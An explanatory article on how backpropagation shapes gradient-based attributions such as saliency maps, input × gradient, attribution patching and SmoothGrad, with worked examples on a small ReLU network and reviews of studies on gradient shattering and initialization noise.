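# How backpropagation distorts gradient-based explanations of neural networks

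## How a backward pass becomes a saliency map

A gradient-based explanation of a neural network is a set of scores, computed from derivatives, for the parts of an input or of the network itself. Each score, called an attribution, represents how much one part contributed to a chosen output, such as an image classifier's score for "cow" or a language model's score for "Rome" as the next word. When the parts are pixels, researchers usually draw the attributions over the image as a heat map, called a saliency map. People use these maps to check whether a classifier relied on the cow or on the grass behind it, and they compute attributions in the same way to find which components of a language model supply a fact.

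The derivatives come from backpropagation, the procedure that also trains the network. In training, a program runs the network on an example (the forward pass), then applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output back towards the input (the backward pass) to work out how each weight should change. For an explanation, the weights stay fixed and the program carries the chain rule all the way to the input. One backward pass gives a derivative for every pixel, so the method takes very little compute. But each derivative is calculated through every layer between the output and the pixel, so it can be noisy, vanish, include one effect twice or pick up a pattern from the architecture. An attribution is faithful to the extent that it predicts how the output changes when the feature is changed, and a map can look convincing without being faithful.

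Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew some of the first saliency maps for deep image classifiers. They began with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight is an obvious measure of its importance. A deep network's score is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a particular image (the first-order Taylor expansion). The weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel, which together make up the input gradient. To draw the gradient, Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. The brightest pixels on the map are those where a small change would affect the score most.

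They expected such pixels to lie on the object, and to a fair degree they did. Combined with colour segmentation, the maps gave bounding boxes with a 46.4% error rate in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The winning system, which was trained on marked object locations, had an error rate of 29.9%. So the maps carry information about where the object is, but that doesn't mean they show what the score depends on.

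### A network small enough to do by hand

This example uses a network with two inputs, two hidden units, one output and no constant (bias) terms. The hidden units compute z₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and z₂ = −x₁ + x₂. The output is y = 2·ReLU(z₁) + 3·ReLU(z₂). ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a standard nonlinearity that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. It acts as a gate that is open when z is positive and closed when z is negative.

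Let x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. The forward pass gives z₁ = 5 and z₂ = −2. The first hidden unit outputs 5 because its gate is open, and the second outputs 0 because its gate is closed. The network's output is 2·5 + 3·0 = 10.

The backward pass starts from the output. One more unit of activation after the first gate would add 2 to y, and one more after the second would add 3, so the signal on the output side of the gates is (2, 3). To get past the gates, the chain rule multiplies each number by the derivative of its ReLU, which is 1 for an open gate and 0 for a closed one. The signal becomes (2, 0). The first-layer weights then carry it to the inputs:

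- for x₁: 2·1 + 0·(−1) = 2
- for x₂: 2·2 + 0·1 = 4

The input gradient is therefore (2, 4). It is easy to check: raising x₁ from 3 to 3.1 raises y from 10 to 10.2.

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write the same calculation as a sum over paths. Each path from an input to the output contributes the product of the weights and gate derivatives along it. Here x₁ has two paths, one through each hidden unit, and the closed gate blocks one of them. A deep network has too many paths to list, and which ones are open depends on the input.

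The other basic attribution, input × gradient, multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. That gives 3·2 = 6 for x₁ and 1·4 = 4 for x₂, so x₁ ranks higher even though x₂ has the larger gradient.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The flip occurs because the two scores measure different things. Sensitivity is how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature, while contribution is how much of the output is due to the feature's presence.

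Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ = $100,000 and x₂ = $1,000 are the sums invested. The second investment is the better place for an extra dollar, because it returns almost ten times as much per dollar as the first. But it is also true that the first investment contributed more to the final capital, supplying $105,000 of the $115,000, while the second supplied only $10,000.

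A contribution, unlike a sensitivity, requires a baseline, which is the reference input the feature is measured against. In the investment example, the baseline is zero dollars. For images it is often a black picture, and for text it can be a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation.

In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so the effect of a tiny change can be scaled up to give the effect of any change. Input × gradient therefore equals the drop in output when a feature is set to zero, and its sum over a group of features equals the drop when the whole group is set to zero. A feature's contribution is its sensitivity multiplied by its distance from the baseline, so the two rankings agree if all features are equally far from the baseline. Ancona and colleagues proved that on a linear model input × gradient gives the same answer as removing features one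 at a time and as three more elaborate methods. They also proved that on nonlinear models none of these methods can predict the effect of removing every possible subset of features.

The small ReLU network illustrates the problem. Setting x₁ to zero changes z₁ to 2 and z₂ to 1, which opens the closed gate, so the output falls only to 2·2 + 3·1 = 7.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 3 | 1 |
| Input gradient | 2 | 4 |
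| Input × gradient | 6 | 4 |
| Actual drop in y when the feature becomes 0 | 3 | 4 |

Input × gradient credits x₁ with twice the drop in output that removing it causes, and ranks it above x₂ even though removing x₂ causes a larger drop. This happens because the slope at x₁ = 3 does not hold all the way down to zero. It is 2 between 1 and 3, but −1 between 0 and 1, where the other gate is open. The average slope from 0 to 3 is 1, so the true drop is 3 × 1 = 3.

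The products in the table add up to the output, 6 + 4 = 10. This property, called completeness, means that attributions sum to the output or to its change from the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) state that input × gradient is complete only when the model is linear. That condition is slightly too strict, because input × gradient is also complete for a ReLU network without bias terms, which is a weighted sum of its inputs for any fixed pattern of open gates. Completeness checks only the total, and the table shows that an individual feature's score can be poor even when the total is correct.

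### Three sources of artefacts

An artefact is structure in an attribution that comes from how the backward signal is computed or read, not from how the output depends on the feature. Artefacts have at least three sources, which require different repairs.

One problem is that an exact derivative can be too local to measure an input's contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is input × gradient, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Backpropagation computes the slope correctly, and the error is in treating that slope as x's contribution. Measuring the contribution requires comparing outputs over a wider range of x.

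The architecture can also produce a pattern in the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, analysed a network that slides a single 3×3 filter over a grey-scale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Nine filter positions cover each pixel, and the derivative for that pixel is the sum of the weights applied to it at the positions where the ReLU gate is open. In an even stretch of sky all nine gates are in the same state, so neighbouring pixels get the same value. At an edge some gates are open and others closed, so the value changes. The map therefore traces the edges of the picture even when the filter is random and untrained. The derivative is again exact, but the outline is not evidence of anything the network learned in training.

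Finally, some methods deliberately alter the backward rule, usually to get a cleaner picture. As Simonyan and colleagues showed, DeconvNet, an early visualisation method, matches ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLU, where it passes the backward signal if that signal is positive, whether or not the gate was open in the forward pass. In the small network the backward signal at the gates was (2, 3). Both numbers are positive, so both pass, and the inputs receive 2·1 + 3·(−1) = −1 and 2·2 + 3·1 = 7. The score for x₁ is now negative, although raising x₁ raises the output. Guided Backpropagation, a later variant, requires both an open gate and a positive signal. Maps from either method may be useful pictures, but their values are generally not derivatives of the output, so one cannot read them as sensitivities.

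### The same gradient inside a language model

The backward pass can stop before it reaches the input. A program can read the derivative at any internal activation and use it to score components of a language model, such as a single neuron or an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text).

Here, activation patching provides a direct measurement for comparison. It replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. Then she runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation with its saved value from the Louvre run, and measures how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". According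 to *PatchLens* (2026), such an experiment takes three forward passes, one for each prompt and one with the patch.

The choice of prompts determines which components the experiment can find. Comparing the Louvre and Colosseum prompts identifies the components that handle the landmark, while comparing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version would identify those that handle the language. The direction of copying matters too. If a behaviour needs two components at once, copying the wrong activation into either one breaks it, so both show up as necessary. Copying the right activation into just one of them, on the prompt where the behaviour is absent, doesn't restore it, so the experiment misses both.

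The drawback is cost, since every component needs a forward pass of its own. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Attribution patching is the cheap estimate. It takes the change in the activation between the two prompts and multiplies it by the gradient of the output measure on the original prompt:

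estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

where a is the activation on the original prompt, a′ its value on the other one, and m the measure of interest, such as the difference between the scores for "Rome" and "Paris". Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component. Apart from the sign, this is input × gradient again, with the activation from the other prompt as the baseline.

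In the small network, let the second input be (0, 1). Patching the activation behind the closed gate changes it from 0 to 1 and raises y by 3. The estimate is 1·3 = 3, which is exact. Patching z₂, the same unit just before its gate, changes it from −2 to 1 and also raises y by 3, but the estimate is zero because the gradient at z₂ is zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) defines the error as this gap between the true effect and the estimate, and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) attributes it to curvature, which a linear approximation ignores. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the estimate as a filter, ranking all components by it and patching the top ones exactly. This weeds out components with inflated scores, but it can miss an important component whose estimate is near zero, because that component ranks low.

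### How researchers test an attribution

The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* stresses that nobody has a ground truth for explanations, so researchers evaluate saliency maps by checking what the scores predict.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced two tests of saliency maps for images. The deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. A steep fall, and so a small area under the curve, indicates a better map. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, and a large area indicates a better map. The results also depend on what fills the place of the missing pixels. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour, because a good classifier can guess the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of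 the image, because sharp-edged fragments on a plain background can themselves look like an object.

For text, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed a similar pair of tests. Comprehensiveness is the probability of the predicted class on the full text minus its probability after the top-scoring tokens are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the full-text probability minus the probability on the top-scoring tokens alone, and lower is better. *ERASER* averages each score over cuts at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. All four tests give the network inputs unlike those it trained on, which biases the results.

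The model-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues keeps the input fixed and replaces the trained weights with random ones, typically from the output layer downwards. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. Passing the test is a minimum requirement and does not show that a map is faithful. The result can also depend on how one compares the maps. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers in an ImageNet classifier, the input × gradient map of a bird still looked like the bird, because the method multiplies the gradient by the image itself. Yet the rank correlation between the original and new signed scores had fallen to about zero.

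## Gradient shattering and other explanations of noisy maps

The input gradient of a deep image classifier usually looks grainy. Bright pixels appear on the background as well as on the object, and a pixel with a large derivative is often next to one with a derivative near zero. Backpropagation computes these derivatives correctly, so the grain is not a numerical error. Researchers who study saliency maps often attribute it to gradient shattering, in which the gradient of a deep ReLU network changes so abruptly from one input to the next that it resembles random noise. Others attribute it to irrelevant features that the network fails to discard in the forward pass, or to the random weights from which training starts.

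### Shattering in a network with one input

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) wrote *The Shattered Gradients Problem* to explain why residual networks (resnets) train so much better than ordinary feedforward networks of the same depth, not to explain saliency maps. A resnet has skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that a signal can bypass the layer. Very deep networks used to be hard to train because gradients shrank towards zero or grew very large as they passed back through the layers. By 2017 engineers could prevent both problems with well-scaled initial weights and batch normalisation, which gives each unit's values a mean of zero and a variance of one across a batch of examples. Resnets still trained better, so feedforward networks had to have some other problem.

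To look for gradient shattering, Balduzzi and colleagues built a network that is easy to plot because it takes one number and returns one number. Each hidden layer has 200 ReLU units. They set the weights at random and, without training the network, computed the derivative of the output with respect to the input at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. If every unit were linear, a plot of these derivatives would be a flat line.

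With one hidden layer, the derivative is the sum of the output weights of all units whose gates are open. As the input increases, gates open one after another, and each adds a random weight to the sum. The derivative therefore follows a random walk, or brown noise. Neighbouring inputs have similar derivatives because they share nearly all their open gates. With 24 layers, the derivative resembles white noise, in which the value at one point does not help predict the value at the next.

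### Counting shared paths

The explanation comes from writing the gradient as a sum over open paths, each contributing the product of its weights. Suppose a network has L layers of N units, and its weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 2/N, a standard choice for ReLU networks. Balduzzi and colleagues consider a "typical" pair of inputs, for which each input opens half the gates in every layer and a quarter of the gates are open for both, as if a fair coin decided the state of each gate for each input.

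The correlation between the gradients at the two inputs, taken over random draws of the weights, then follows in four steps:

1. A path's product contains L independent weights, so it has mean zero and variance (2/N)^L.
2. Two different paths differ in at least one weight, so their products are uncorrelated. Only a path paired with itself adds to a variance or covariance.
3. Each input has (N/2)^L open paths, so the variance of its gradient is (N/2)^L · (2/N)^L = 1.
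4. The two inputs have (N/4)^L open paths in common, so the covariance is (N/4)^L · (2/N)^L = 1/2^L.

Since both variances are 1, the correlation is also 1/2^L.

If L = 10 and N = 200, each input has 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ open paths. Each path has a variance of 10⁻²⁰, so the total variance is 1. The inputs share 50¹⁰ open paths, or about 9.8 × 10¹⁶, so the correlation is 1/1,024, or roughly 0.001. Each extra layer halves the fraction of one input's open paths that the other shares.

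This result depends heavily on the assumption that a quarter of the gates are open for both inputs. If that share is c, and half the gates are still open for each input, the same calculation gives (2c)^L. For c = 0.45 and ten layers, that is 0.35 instead of 0.001. Balduzzi and colleagues found that a quarter is right on average in networks with batch normalisation. Without it, the share rises with depth, and by layer 50 most units are either open for every input or closed for every input. A unit that is always open behaves like a linear one, so it cannot contribute to shattering. Batch normalisation therefore makes shattering worse in a feedforward network, though it helps training in other ways. The formula describes typical pairs of data points, which are usually quite different images. An image and a slightly altered copy share many more gates, so their gradients should be more alike than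 the formula suggests.

### What skip connections change

In a resnet, a path can go through a layer's weights or bypass them, and the bypass is open for every input. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + 1 and the covariance by 1 + ½, where the first term comes from the bypass. After L layers, the variance is 2^L, the covariance is (3/2)^L, and the correlation is (3/4)^L. The correlation still decays exponentially, though more slowly than 1/2^L, and the variance now explodes.

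Batch normalisation solves both problems in a resnet. It keeps each layer's contribution at a fixed size while the signal on the skip connections accumulates, so each later layer changes a smaller fraction of the total. Engineers can weaken the contributions further by multiplying them by a constant β, typically between 0.1 and 0.3. The variance becomes β²(L − 1) + 1, and the correlation falls roughly as 1/(β√L).

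For a 100-layer resnet, Balduzzi and colleagues give a typical correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1. The rough formula reproduces the 0.1 but gives 1 instead of 0.7. The exact product in their proof gives 0.7, from a covariance of about 1.41 and a variance of 1.99. The table shows the values from their expressions at two depths.

| Untrained network | Correlation, L = 10 | Correlation, L = 100 |
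|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.001 | effectively 0 |
| Resnet, no batch normalisation | 0.06 | effectively 0 |
| Resnet, batch normalisation, β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| Resnet, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.7 |

The theorems cover fully connected networks, but Balduzzi and colleagues saw the same pattern in convolutional ones. They compared gradients across batches of 256 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In two-layer networks, groups of images had visibly similar gradients. These groups were absent in the 50-layer feedforward network but remained in the 50-layer resnet with β = 0.1.

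They also tested whether shattering makes deep networks hard to train. They set the initial weights so that pairs of ReLUs cancelled each other's nonlinearity, which made the network linear at the start of training and therefore free of shattering. With this "looks linear" initialisation, feedforward networks of up to 198 layers reached about the same test accuracy as resnets. An ordinary ReLU network of that depth did worse than a linear classifier.

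That is good evidence about training but not about saliency maps, which Balduzzi and colleagues did not study. Their analysis applies to networks with random weights, and they expected shattering to decrease during training.

### From two inputs to one map

Shattering would not by itself explain a noisy map, even if it survived training unchanged. The theorems are about how the gradients at two inputs compare, whereas the noise in a map is variation between neighbouring pixels of the gradient at one input.

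Noise within a single map doesn't imply that gradients at different inputs are uncorrelated, or vice versa. A linear classifier with random weights has the same gradient at every image, so the correlation between inputs is 1, yet its map looks like television static. Conversely, a function could have a gradient that is a smooth blob at every image but switches sign unpredictably from image to image. Each of its maps would be smooth, but its gradients would be uncorrelated.

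The path argument even suggests that depth does not affect how grainy the gradient map of an untrained network is. In a fully connected network, paths that start from different pixels have different first-layer weights, so the derivatives for any two pixels are uncorrelated, whether the network has one layer or fifty. The map therefore looks like static even when the network is too shallow for shattering to occur.

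Shattering can therefore explain the noise in a real saliency map only if the gradient still varies sharply around real images after training and something turns that variation between inputs into variation between pixels.

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue for the second step. They approximate the trained network by a kernel model, which scores an image by its similarity to the training images. For a ReLU network, the similarity function has a sharp point where the two images match. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph have similar values, so the difference between the photograph and a training image changes gradually from pixel to pixel, and at some places it passes through zero. The gradient of the similarity function jumps there. Sharp changes in how the network responds to pixel values thus become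 sharp changes between neighbouring pixels in the map. The argument requires strongly correlated pixels, and its strength depends on how accurate the kernel approximation is.

They tested the prediction by training convolutional networks with the corner of the ReLU rounded to different degrees. They measured grain by the map's expected frequency, which is higher when more of the map's variation is fine-grained. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it was 0.390 with the standard ReLU and 0.202 with a rounded one. Because little else differed between the networks, this is fairly strong evidence that the ReLU's sharp corner causes some of the grain. The smoother networks were less accurate when training ran until it levelled off.

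Their other experiments fit shattering less well. Depth had little effect on the fine-grained part of the map. Skip connections, which greatly reduce shattering, if anything made it slightly larger. Batch normalisation increased it considerably, which does agree with Balduzzi and colleagues' observation about feedforward networks. Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge the tension over skip connections but don't resolve it. The two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other, because one concerns pairs of inputs in untrained networks and the other concerns pixels in trained ones. But it seems wrong to cite the 1/2^L theorem to explain deep classifiers' grainy maps when depth barely affects the grain.

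These results also call for caution. The main experiments used networks of three to five layers and stopped training at 60–80% validation accuracy. In a vision transformer, which has a different architecture, the smooth activation GELU gave a slightly higher expected frequency than ReLU (0.248 against 0.239), the opposite of the prediction. This matters because, as *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, smooth activations are now the norm in image models. Their gradients have no jumps, but can still change steeply.

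### Shattering after training

Tracking the correlation between input gradients at different images during training would directly test whether training reduces shattering. Recent papers have measured related quantities instead.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) compares the gradients with respect to the weights for pairs of images, before and after training, on CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. After training, images of the same class had very similar gradients, while the similarity between classes fell to nearly zero. If input gradients behaved the same way, training would restore a good deal of their structure. However, weight gradients also depend on the activations, so two images can have similar weight gradients partly because they activate the same units.

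*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) studies the regions of input space within which a ReLU network is exactly linear. The gradient is constant inside each region and can jump at its boundary. In the paper's experiments, a measure of the density of these regions near the data fell late in training, as the networks became more robust to small adversarial changes to the input. Fewer boundaries near the data mean fewer places where the gradient can jump, which again supports Balduzzi and colleagues' expectation.

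A trained network can still have an unstable gradient. In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) added noise to the input of a neural weather model. The noise changed the forecast by only about 1%, but visibly changed the gradient map. They cite shattering as the source of noise in raw gradients, but the attributions they measured moved coherently, often to nearby places on the weather map. White noise would have changed the attribution at each location independently.

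So training probably reduces shattering, but some instability remains. It is unknown how much of the noise in an ordinary saliency map comes from that instability. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats it as uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method.

### Irrelevant features in the forward pass

Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, complained that researchers had built a series of attribution methods on untested explanations of the noise. They proposed that the noise starts in the forward pass. If an irrelevant feature, such as a patch of background, produces positive values in every layer, its gates are open and the backward signal reaches it. Its pixels then get a nonzero derivative, even though they hardly matter to the decision.

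In one experiment, Kim and colleagues replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10×10 patch of random pixel values and trained a network on the altered images. The patch could not help with classification, and test accuracy barely changed, but the saliency maps still had clearly nonzero values inside the patch. The researchers concluded that saliency maps can be "untruthful".

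That conclusion needs some care, because a gradient represents sensitivity, and the network may well have been sensitive to the patch. In the quantitative version of the experiment, every image had the same patch, so training would not teach the network to ignore changes to it, and altering those pixels could change the score. The map would then show sensitivity accurately and mislead only readers who take it to show what helps tell the classes apart.

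In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues marked the object and the background in 100 correctly classified images, then blanked out the network's activations for one or the other in random order. After each step, they measured how far the correct class's score was above the next highest. Blanking the object reduced this margin much more than blanking the background. Yet when they inspected the feature maps by eye, background features seemed to pass through the ReLUs about as often as object features. The hypothesis depends on this comparison, but they left measuring it quantitatively to future work.

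Their proposed repair, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, changes the backward pass. Where ordinary backpropagation requires only an open gate, RectGrad lets the signal R through a ReLU only if

a · R > τ

where a is the unit's activation and τ is a threshold set separately for each layer, usually so that only the top few per cent of units pass. The product a · R estimates the unit's contribution to the output. At the input, the method multiplies the remaining signal by the pixel values and keeps only positive results. With τ = 0 it reduces to Guided Backpropagation multiplied by the input.

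In an example from the paper, a layer has activations (3, 2, 1, 0) and the output is a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄. The gradient is (1, 10, −100, 1000), so the products of activation and gradient are 3, 20, −100 and 0. If the gradient may pass through only one unit, RectGrad selects the second, because it has the largest positive product. The fourth unit has the largest gradient, but its product is 0 because it is inactive.

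The third unit, which lowers the output by 100, also gets nothing. Kim and colleagues defend this by arguing that a classifier picks the class with the highest score, so an explanation should focus on the units that raise the score. A RectGrad map doesn't show what counted against a class, however large the effect was.

RectGrad produced cleaner maps than the other methods tested, with less attribution on the background and less variation from pixel to pixel. Background noise remained in the competing methods' maps even when Kim and colleagues discarded the weakest attributions at the end, keeping only the top 5% in the visual comparisons. Following the signal backward through a larger network, Inception V4, they saw small values in irrelevant regions grow layer by layer until they were prominent at the input. By then a single cut-off could not separate them from the rest, whereas RectGrad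 had removed them early.

To check whether the maps identified useful pixels, Kim and colleagues used two tests that retrain the classifier. "Remove and retrain" replaces the highest-ranked pixels in the dataset with a constant, trains a new network, and measures its accuracy. "Keep and retrain" replaces the lowest-ranked pixels instead. They ran each test on CIFAR-10 with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels replaced, training three networks each time. The scores below summarise the accuracy curves, and lower scores are better on both tests.

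| Ranking of pixels | Remove and retrain | Keep and retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Input gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| Input × gradient | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

The plain input gradient did no better than a random ranking. RectGrad came first on both tests. It was much better than any other method at finding pixels the classifier didn't need, but at finding the most important pixels it beat input × gradient by only 0.0023, and RectGrad itself multiplies by the input at the end. Because these tests train new networks, they measure whether the selected pixels are informative about the class, which is not quite the same as whether the original network used them.

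RectGrad's success does not confirm the hypothesis behind it either, because thresholding at every layer would remove weak, scattered signals whatever their cause. Kim and colleagues also point to adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) likewise says that networks trained this way often have sharper and sparser gradients. These networks may learn to discard weakly relevant features, as the hypothesis suggests. But adversarial training also makes the output less sensitive to small input changes, so we would also expect cleaner maps if unstable gradients caused the noise.

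### Variation from the initial weights

Even a clean map may depend on randomness in training. Training starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data give different networks, often with nearly the same accuracy. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much the maps of such networks differ.

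They trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on Imagenette, all of which reached a validation accuracy between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each validation image, they computed the input gradient of every copy, then took the mean and standard deviation across copies at each pixel. They defined the signal-to-noise ratio as the overall size of the mean map divided by the overall size of the standard deviations. A ratio above 1 means that the part the copies share is larger than the part that varies between them.

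The average for the input gradient was 0.59, so the variation was about 70% larger than the common signal. This implies that the maps of two copies, compared as lists of numbers, have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25, where 1 would mean the same pattern. In some examples, which Woerl and colleagues picked by hand to show large differences, two networks highlighted almost entirely different parts of the picture, so the variation is not limited to fine detail that a viewer could ignore.

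Still, 0.59 is well above chance. If the 30 maps had nothing in common, their mean would not be exactly zero, and the ratio would be about 0.18. In Balduzzi and colleagues' untrained networks, the gradient at any input averages to zero over random weights, so there is no common signal. Training on the same data creates one, but the part of each map that is specific to its network is larger than the shared part.

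Other attribution methods had the same problem to varying degrees. For ResNet18 on Imagenette, SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution by comparing the output with different sets of features present, had a ratio of 0.39, lower than the plain gradient's. Grad-CAM, which stops the backward pass at a late layer and produces a coarse map, was the only method to exceed 1, with a ratio of 2.36. Woerl and colleagues point out that a low ratio doesn't make a method bad, because a method that picks up exactly what one network uses will also pick up what is peculiar to that network.

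Several further experiments looked for the source of the variation:

- **Initial weights or training order.** In another set of ResNet18 models the ratio was 0.69. Giving every copy the same initial weights raised it to only 0.83, so the random order of examples also contributes a good deal.
- **Training procedure.** A slower, more conventional training schedule gave 0.79. Replacing batch normalisation with a different kind of normalisation made almost no difference (0.70 against 0.69).
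- **Size and nonlinearity.** On small pictures of clothing, they trained 20 networks for each of many designs, with one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters. Wider networks had higher ratios and deeper ones had lower ratios. Adding ReLUs or max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area, caused the sharpest drop.

The effect of depth resembles shattering, but it was found by comparing different trained networks on one image, whereas Balduzzi and colleagues compared different images in one random network. Sharp corners don't seem to be essential either. Woerl and colleagues still saw strong variation in one of their larger models that used softplus, a rounded ReLU. This test was less controlled than the one by Mehrpanah and colleagues, because the ReLU models that Woerl and colleagues used for comparison differed in architecture or dataset. If both results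 hold up, rounding the ReLU makes each map smoother without making the maps from retrained networks match.

To reduce the noise, Woerl and colleagues average the maps of many independently trained networks. The random part shrinks with the square root of the number of networks, so averaging 30 improves the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5 times and averaging 50 about 7 times. This suits a scientist who uses the classifier to learn about the data, for example to find which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will respond to treatment, because anything specific to one training run is noise for that purpose. But an auditor who has to explain one deployed model needs to know that model's peculiarities, and the average describes the whole group of networks instead.

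Coarser comparisons may require less retraining. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) scores whole regions of an image and correlates the region scores of different models. Attribution maps vary with the random seed, but these correlations remained stable across ResNet50 and InceptionV3 models trained with different seeds.

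## Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input

Averaging the maps of 30 retrained networks reduces noise, but few people who want to explain one classifier can train 29 more. Keeping the one network and averaging its maps over noisy copies of the image takes much less computation. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed this method in *SmoothGrad*, which is also the method's name.

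They started from the behaviour of a single pixel. They added faint noise to an image and moved in small steps from the original to the noisy version. The two looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image in between correctly. Yet the pixel's derivatives changed considerably along the way, even compared with the largest derivative in the map. If the derivative is that unstable, its average over nearby images should be more informative than its value at one. SmoothGrad estimates this average in three steps:

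1. Add independent Gaussian noise, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to every pixel value.
2. Run the network on the noisy copy and backpropagate the class score f to the input.
3. Repeat with fresh noise until there are n gradients, then average them pixel by pixel.

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10–20% of the input range (the highest possible pixel value minus the lowest) and saw little change beyond 50 copies. With 50 copies, an explanation takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes instead of one of each.

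SmoothGrad's results were judged by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, its maps were consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps, and it helped most when the object had a uniform background. The SmoothGrad paper calls its explanation for these results a conjecture, and accepts that the noise might instead affect some textures more than others.

### The gradient of a blurred function

As n grows, SmoothGrad converges to the expected gradient over the noise. Averaging and differentiating give the same result in either order, so this limit is also the gradient of a blurred function:

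E[∇f(x + ε)] = ∇f_σ(x), where f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

Here f_σ(x) is the network's average score on noisy copies of x. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the sensitivities of this smoothed model rather than those of the network. Sarpong and Commey point out that this holds only for signed gradients. If a program takes absolute values before averaging, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

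In the two-input network from the first section, the first gate is open and the second is closed at the input (3, 1), but noise sometimes closes the first or opens the second. Averaging the gradients over noisy copies therefore weights each path by the probability that its gate is open.

| σ | First gate open | Second gate open | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 2 | 4 |
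| 1 | 98.7% | 7.9% | 1.74 | 4.19 |
| 3 | 77.2% | 31.9% | 0.59 | 4.04 |
| 10 | 58.8% | 44.4% | −0.15 | 3.69 |

As σ increases further, both probabilities approach one half and the gradient approaches (−0.5, 3.5), whatever the input. The score for x₁ changes sign, and with very wide noise the attribution describes the network in general rather than its response to this input.

SmoothGrad smooths the gradient through the higher derivatives in its Taylor series, which consists of the plain gradient plus higher derivatives multiplied by powers of σ. The leading correction is σ²/2 times the sum of the gradient's second derivatives, which is negative at a peak and positive in a trough, so it flattens both. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (Seo, Choe and colleagues, 2018) derived this series but found no separate smoothing term, and concluded that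 SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. The series requires a smooth function. In a ReLU network, the higher derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the series misses the jumps that SmoothGrad averages over.

### Choosing the number of copies and the noise level

The square-root rule for averaging retrained networks also applies to noisy copies. If each copy's gradient at a pixel has an independent error with standard deviation s, the error in the average of n copies has standard deviation s/√n. Averaging 50 copies therefore cuts the error about sevenfold, and halving it again takes 200 copies in total. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a result consistent with this for an image of a dog, whose map settled down at around 50 to 70 copies.

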